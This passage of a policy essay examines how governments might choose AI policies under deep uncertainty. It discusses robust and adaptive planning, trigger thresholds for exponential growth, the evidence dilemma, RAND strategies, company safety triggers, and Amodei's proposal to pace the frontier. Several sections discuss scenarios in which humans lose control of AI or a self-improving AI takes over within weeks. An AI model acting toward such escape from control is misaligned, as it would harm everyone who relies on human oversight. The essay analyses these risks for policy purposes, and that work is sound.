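Water planners have models that they can check against past rainfall and demand. Even Sacramento's simple model was based on a detailed one that the council already used. The climate study could take many of its ranges from published research, such as how much economic growth responds to energy costs. But there is no accepted model of how an AI policy affects the speed of research, the behaviour of companies and the chance of losing control. Analysts could test policies in several rival models, but someone would have to build each of them, and a policy might fail in a way that none of the models includes.

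The people affected by an AI policy will also respond to it. A company may move its research abroad to avoid a licence, and a rival government may speed up if it thinks another has slowed down, whereas a drought doesn't become worse because a city has prepared for it. Decision theorists generally advise defining the futures in a table so that the choice of policy doesn't affect which one happens, but that is difficult with AI. In the invented case, light rules score about 59 on average if all four futures are equally likely. If light rules encourage a race that raises the chance of fast, hard-to-control AI from 25% to 40%, and the other three futures stay equally likely, their expected score falls to 49.

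Some of the possible losses from AI are permanent. A water agency that misjudges the climate can buy expensive water for a few years and change its plan. If people lose control of AI, they may have no chance to correct the mistake. Scenario discovery therefore has to be more accurate for AI. Boxes that cover 75% of the failures may be good enough for a water agency, but a government could not ignore the other 25% if each was a catastrophe.

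A fixed threshold would help here only if at least one policy met it in every plausible future. In the invented case, a minimum score of 20 eliminates light rules and leaves the other two policies. If every policy leads to catastrophe in some future, the threshold eliminates them all, and the government has to go back to comparing probabilities.

### Proposals to use the method for AI

*Rebooting AI Governance* argues for using methods like RDM on AI, and *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* applies the approach to crisis planning. However, no published analysis seems to have run an AI policy through thousands of simulated futures, identified the conditions in which it fails, and revised it in response.

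A first attempt would probably have to be small. Analysts could take one policy that both sides already support, such as independent audits, and apply the method from the lake example. The AI Futures Project would supply one model of AI's effects and Narayanan and Kapoor another, and each side would choose its own measures of success. The analysts would then look for the conditions in which audits fail in each model, and for changes that help in both.

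Building those models would be most of the work. The AI Futures Project already has a numerical model of when AI might take over programming, but its forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Narayanan and Kapoor would have to put numbers on a view they have so far chosen to express in words.

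## Policies that hold across futures, and plans that change

A town beside a rising sea can build a wall high enough for any plausible sea level, or it can build a lower wall on foundations strong enough to let it add height if the sea rises quickly. The high wall is statically robust because it works in every plausible future without anyone changing it. The low wall is adaptively robust. It costs much less if the sea rises slowly, but it works only if someone measures the sea, decides in time and still has the money to build.

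Governments have received proposals for AI policies designed to hold across many futures and for plans designed to change. A policy that works in most futures may still be a mistake in another, so it helps to ask which one.

### Resilience and better evidence

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prefer policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They think resilience suits AI better than trying to judge every risk before release, because nobody can foresee all the uses of a general-purpose system. Making companies pay for harm afterwards also helps, but victims may struggle to prove what caused it.

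Their proposals fall into four groups:

- protecting institutions that AI could weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building the capacity to respond, through research funding, disclosure by developers and technical staff in government
- direct defences, such as early-warning systems, incident reports and legal protection for whistleblowers and researchers
- keeping AI competitive and widely available, including models that anyone can download, with several regulators instead of one

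Narayanan and Kapoor expect all of these to help whatever AI becomes, except wide availability, which they acknowledge might make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue wide availability cautiously for now and be ready to change course. But a government can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, so that readiness gives little protection if wide availability turns out to be a mistake.

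The opposite policy, restricting powerful AI to a few companies, would be a mistake if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, which let a single worm infect a large share of computers. A government that relied on restriction would also have few other defences if someone stole or leaked a model.

The less controversial measures could fail in a different way. Resilience depends on society surviving the first harm and learning from it. If an AI took control within weeks, better incident reports would come too late. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such sudden scenarios, so they can treat resilience as the main defence.

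They also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in its own right. Officials could pay for research on how criminals actually use AI, require companies to report failures, and tell researchers what evidence would change a policy. When comparing policies, they could also consider how much they would learn from each. This doesn't always favour one option. For example, open models let more researchers study the risks, while closed models make it easier to monitor how people use them.

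Gathering evidence is cheap and probably does little harm by itself in any future. But it becomes a mistake if a government delays other action until it has the evidence, and the danger arrives before then.

### Riding out the race to AGI

Other proposals concern rivalry between states. In a RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) start from the belief that the first country to build AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They think an all-out race driven by that belief would itself endanger the United States. They want the US to be able to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than try to win the race or slow it, by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces.

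Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* explains the reasoning behind a related RAND proposal, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. He was responding to "mutual assured AI malfunction", a 2025 proposal in which great powers deter one another by threatening to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. Mazarr doubts that either the US or China could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other country without nuclear weapons. He also sees no obvious point at which a government would know to attack. He argues that peace during the Cold War depended on each side's ability to survive a first strike and retaliate. He therefore wants the US to watch Chinese AI projects closely but promise not to attack them, and to keep investing in its own AI and protect its infrastructure.

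Mazarr explicitly assumes that superintelligence will emerge unevenly through many small steps, so that no country suddenly gains a decisive lead. If a self-improving AI did give one country such a lead within months, a rival that had chosen to ride out the transition might have no second chance. Mazarr thinks his strategy has enough "shock absorbers" for a more sudden transition, but it is hard to know whether defences designed against today's attacks would hold against a far more capable opponent.

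AGI Rideout would also be inadequate if the main danger came from a country's own AI. Frelinger and Mueller deliberately do not try to change the pace of AI progress, so their strategy gives American laboratories no extra time to learn how to control their systems. If AI proves normal, adopting the strategy would be a much smaller mistake, since stronger networks and power grids are useful against ordinary attacks. A July 2026 RAND paper suggests that if AI incidents become common, the ability to manage them could become a competitive advantage for firms and countries.

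### What "no regrets" means

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, looked for actions that people could support without agreeing on a forecast. In September 2025 it brought about 80 people to the US Capitol for an event held with, and partly funded by, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports that participants disagreed about dates and about the term AGI, but broadly supported "no-regrets" actions.

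The organisation then drew up six options. The government could define dangerous capabilities and the signs that AI is approaching them, build its own capacity to test AI, and rehearse crises in war games. It could also set up confidential channels for companies to report incidents, create a centre to coordinate federal agencies, and work more closely with allies. Individual participants did not necessarily endorse these options.

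A no-regrets action leaves a country no worse off than doing nothing, but it can still have a large regret in the technical sense if a much better policy was available. Suppose a government can afford only one programme. Crisis planning would be worth 3 units in every future, while a reliable way to shut down rogue AI would be worth 20 if AI is hard to control and nothing otherwise. Crisis planning is then a no-regrets action, but if AI is hard to control, its regret is 17, the difference between 20 and 3.

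These actions could be a mistake if AI is hard to control and officials treat them as a substitute for stronger measures. If progress stalls, the only loss is the cost of some tests, exercises and a new office.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues use the more careful phrase "low-regret" and set stricter tests. They work with the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, and their proposals concern AI that automates AI research. Each policy must be cheap or clearly useful even if AI research is never automated. It should target only activities that could do serious, irreversible harm. It should not slow the spread of existing AI, put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

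One of their 23 proposals is to give the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at least $84 million a year. Others would speed up development of tools that let rival countries check how each other's computing centres are used. Like the six options, most of these proposals prepare a government to act later, so their value depends on whether it will act in time.

### Deciding when to switch

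In the early 2010s, Dutch water researchers developed a method for planning such changes, called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. Planners first agree on what a policy has to achieve, then find each policy's tipping point, the conditions under which it no longer achieves this. For example, a sea wall might become inadequate once the sea has risen 40 centimetres. Planners can agree on that figure even if they disagree about whether the sea will reach that level in 2060 or 2100.

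Next the planners map which policies could follow one another, where they could switch between them, and which choices would close off later ones. For instance, if a town builds houses right behind its wall, it may have no room to widen the wall. The planners then choose a first policy and any preparations needed to keep the later ones possible.

A pathway for AI might begin with compulsory incident reports. These stop being enough once an AI can do serious damage before anyone reads the report. The government might then require outside tests before release, but these become inadequate once a model is dangerous while it is still inside the company that trained it. The government would then need some control over training.

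Finally, the planners choose signposts and triggers. A signpost is a measure they watch, such as sea level, and a trigger is the value at which they start the next action. The trigger has to come before the tipping point because every action has a lead time, the delay before it takes effect. Suppose a new sea wall takes 20 years to build and the tipping point is a rise of 40 centimetres. Work must start when the sea has risen 30 centimetres if it is rising 5 millimetres a year, or 20 centimetres if it is rising 10 millimetres a year.

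AI measures often grow exponentially, which makes the trigger much more sensitive to speed. If harm begins at level *H*, the measure doubles every *d* months and the action takes *L* months, then

trigger = H × 2^(−L/d)

Suppose harm begins when some measure of AI reaches 64 units, the measure doubles every four months, and a new law takes 18 months to prepare. The measure will double 4.5 times in those 18 months, so the trigger for starting work on the law must be 64 / 2^4.5, or about 2.8 units. If the measure doubles every three months, it will double six times, and the trigger must be 64 / 2⁶, or 1 unit. If AI is already at 1 unit, the government has to start now instead of waiting for a signal.

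The table also includes the doubling times that Fist and colleagues give for AI's abilities in software development (seven months) and cybersecurity (five months). The last column shows the trigger if the government already has the legal power and needs only a month to use it.

| Doubling time | Trigger if the action takes 18 months | Trigger if it takes 1 month |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 10.8 units | 58 units |
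| 5 months | 5.3 units | 56 units |
| 4 months | 2.8 units | 54 units |
| 3 months | 1 unit | 51 units |

With an 18-month lead time, someone who expects a doubling time of seven months and someone who expects three need triggers that differ by a factor of almost eleven, but with a one-month lead time the difference is only 14%. Shortening the lead time therefore lets people who disagree about the speed of AI accept nearly the same plan. This also makes most of the "no-regrets" actions more valuable than they first appear, because test methods, trained staff and rehearsed procedures all shorten the time between a warning and a response.

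Governments sometimes act this quickly. In June 2026, the US used existing powers to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. But officials who can use a power within a month can misuse it just as quickly, so people who distrust the government may prefer the slower process.

### When the trigger is wrong

Small errors in the inputs can make a trigger useless. If officials choose 2.8 units because they expect a four-month doubling time, but the measure doubles every three months, harm begins after 13.5 months. The law arrives four and a half months too late, when the measure has reached about 180 units.

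Late data are just as serious a problem. When the OECD published its AI scenarios in February 2026, its ratings of AI's abilities were 15 months old. If data arrived that late, a law took 18 months and the measure doubled every four months, officials would have to act on a reading of about 0.2 units. Waiting for scheduled reviews adds to the delay. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) suggests reviewing rules every three or six months. A measure that doubles every four months grows nearly threefold between six-monthly reviews.

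The level at which harm begins is even harder to establish. Nobody can calculate how capable an AI must be before people lose control of it, whereas an engineer can calculate what height of water will flow over a wall. Getting *H* wrong by a factor of two makes the timing wrong by one doubling time, or four months in the example. The chosen measure may also not track the danger at all, since an AI that can work on its own for twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous.

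### The evidence dilemma

In the example, a government with an 18-month lead time has to act when AI is at less than 5% of the level that causes harm. Nobody will have seen the harm by then, so a critic can fairly say that there is no direct evidence for the law. If the government waits for clear warning signs at 32 units, it has four months left and the law arrives 14 months late.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". As Xavier summarises it, a government that acts too early may entrench weak or badly aimed rules, while one that waits for better evidence may leave people exposed to harm. The dilemma is worse for AI than for the sea wall because so much of the change in exponential growth comes at the end.

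*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) argues that the case for a strong response can weaken as evidence accumulates. The paper compares this to closing borders in a pandemic, which works best before anyone knows how serious the disease is and may achieve little once it has spread. The analogy is strongest for harms that spread on their own, such as a fault in a widely used model. A government can still deal effectively with harms like biased hiring software after it has studied them.

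Adaptive plans can ease the dilemma by dividing a decision into parts. A government can take the steps that are slow or carry little burden early, such as passing a law that grants a power, and leave the more burdensome step until there is more evidence. It still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

### Adaptive rules so far

Existing rules for AI mostly lack criteria for what information should lead to a change. Kolt and colleagues examined four prominent frameworks, including the EU's AI Act and the risk management framework of the US standards agency. All four can be changed, but none includes such criteria. The EU can revise its list of high-risk uses, for example, but it is unclear what it would have to learn first. The main way to change President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was for the next president to revoke it, which he did.

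Kolt and colleagues don't think vagueness is always a defect, since no rule can anticipate everything and a vague standard gives regulators room for judgment. But it also lets one side claim that the time for action has come while the other claims it hasn't. For example, one threshold the Federation of American Scientists suggests is AI's ability to automate substantial parts of research and development. AI already writes most of the code at leading laboratories, so some people would say it has crossed this threshold, while others would say it is nowhere near.

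The leading companies have clearer triggers. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define capability levels at which they must add safeguards or withhold a model. But these triggers concern each company's own models and treat each kind of danger separately. They provide little guidance for a case that crosses categories, such as a cyberattack that disables safety systems at a biology laboratory. Some triggers can also loosen the rules. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's proposals allow a company to lower its safeguards if a competitor passes a threshold without them.

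Mengesha wants a public authority to keep a Scenario Response Registry. Companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each record what they would do in a given crisis, what would trigger that response, and what resources they had set aside. The authority could then look for gaps and conflicts before a crisis. Companies might also have to post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

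A better trigger alone can't reassure companies that their rivals will act too, but the proposed registry might. In experiments on climate cooperation, players had to contribute enough money between them to avoid a catastrophe. When they were unsure how much was needed, cooperation collapsed, partly because each expected the others to hold back. The registry might also expose how little companies are willing to do, which is one reason they may resist it.

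Xavier proposes a similar system for public bodies, in which a dangerous capability or a pattern of incidents would automatically lead to tighter access, independent review or suspension. An automatic trigger prevents officials from explaining a warning away, but it also makes false alarms more harmful. Mengesha warns that repeated false alarms damage a system's credibility and create pressure to relax it. Neither proposal has been tested in practice.

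### Amodei's plan to slow the frontier

Some choices are difficult to postpone or divide, and slowing the development of the most advanced AI is the main example. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support tools for slowing AI development. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, took up the idea that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing so fast since the summer that work on preventing its risks needed time to catch up.

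On 30 November, Amodei published more detailed proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the essay's five principles for legislation. Developers of the most advanced AI would have to assess its risks, accept outside tests and audits, and give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. They would also face a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could block training that was too dangerous.

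Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and it has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei still opposes a general pause. He thinks a pause is infeasible and would sacrifice great benefits, and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

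Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that there will be six more generations of models between the start of runaway self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days under the proposed law.

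Even these figures overstate the delay, because a company can keep using its previous model while it waits. If each new model makes research 50% faster than the last one did, work that takes 90 days with the old model takes 60 with the new one. A 90-day wait then delays progress by only 30 days, and six such waits delay it by about six months. A 14-day wait delays it by less than five days.

### Whether the plan is regulatory capture

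David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan regulatory capture, meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). In October he had already criticised a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his objection that the bill would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and would eventually apply to many start-ups. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly, although the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX had responded favourably in September.

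People who want stricter regulation have made the same charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition encourages companies to take risks, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race whose pace it wants to set. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks President Trump is foolish to reject regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

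The objection is stronger against some parts of the plan than others. A $5 million audit is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 5% for one that earns $100 million, so a low threshold would protect large companies from small ones. A waiting period would fall mostly on the leaders if it applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own wait does, but it would also make it harder for rivals to catch up if it applied to every large model.

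Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, according to Parekh, so investors don't seem to have expected the plan to cost the company much. One morning's trading is weak evidence of anything more. A company's motives also don't determine whether the danger is real. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous and Anthropic is self-interested should want a different organisation to write the rules, which is roughly Karpf's view.

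### What delay would cost

If AI proves to be a normal technology, a slowdown delays its benefits without preventing a catastrophe. Whether a slowdown is worthwhile therefore depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Suppose, for illustration, that a slowdown forfeits 1 unit of benefits and a catastrophe would destroy 1,000. The slowdown is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the median sceptic ended with a forecast of 0.12% and the median concerned participant with 20%. The slowdown would have to remove more than 83% of the risk to be worthwhile on the sceptic's forecast, but just over 0.5% on the concerned participant's.

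Even on Narayanan and Kapoor's view, some slowdowns would do little harm. If AI's benefits and risks come mainly from its use, as they think, the public loses very little when a laboratory waits 90 days before using its own model for research. They have a stronger case against licensing, bans on open models and a government power to block training, which could reduce competition. The public would lose most from delay if AI is as powerful as Amodei expects, since he thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

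Others think the plan is much too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the US is serious. If China refused to negotiate, he would resume as slowly as the US could without losing its lead.

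| Position | Disputed belief on which it depends |
|---|---|
| Amodei: short waits and outside checks | Safety work can catch up in the time gained, without a long pause |
| Lifland: pause, then negotiate with China | Making superintelligence safe will take many years, and China might agree to slow down |
| Häggström: stop | The danger could be close, and nobody can tell how close |
| Sacks: narrower rules | The proposed rules would burden start-ups more than the danger justifies |
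| Karpf: rules from outside the industry | A company can't fairly set the pace of a race it is winning |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: resilience without drastic restrictions | People can keep advanced AI under control by ordinary means |

No single speed suits all of these views, because a 90-day wait is far too short if Lifland is right and unnecessary if Narayanan and Kapoor are right. Some of the disagreements are about governments and companies, so better forecasts of AI would not settle them.

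### A slowdown that starts later

Fist and colleagues suggest making the slowdown conditional. CAISI would set thresholds for unacceptable risk from automated AI research. If AI crossed one, officials would consider ways to move researchers and computing power away from that research and towards safety, defence and the wider use of existing AI. Fist and colleagues aren't sure the benefits of a slowdown outweigh its drawbacks, so they want the government to prepare for one without committing to it.

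This would do little harm in the future that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, because AI might never reach the threshold, though they might still object to giving the government such a power. The two camps have already agreed, in their joint list of policies, that governments should watch for a rapid and secret rise in AI's capabilities, which could serve as a first signpost. But Lifland wants a pause now rather than waiting for a signpost. Häggström would reject any threshold that people have to recognise as they approach it. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where nobody can see the edge.

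A conditional slowdown also needs a way to check that other countries are keeping to theirs. Fist and colleagues describe several possibilities, including chips that report what code they are running and power meters that reveal what kind of work a data centre is doing. None of these is ready, and by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide are working on them.
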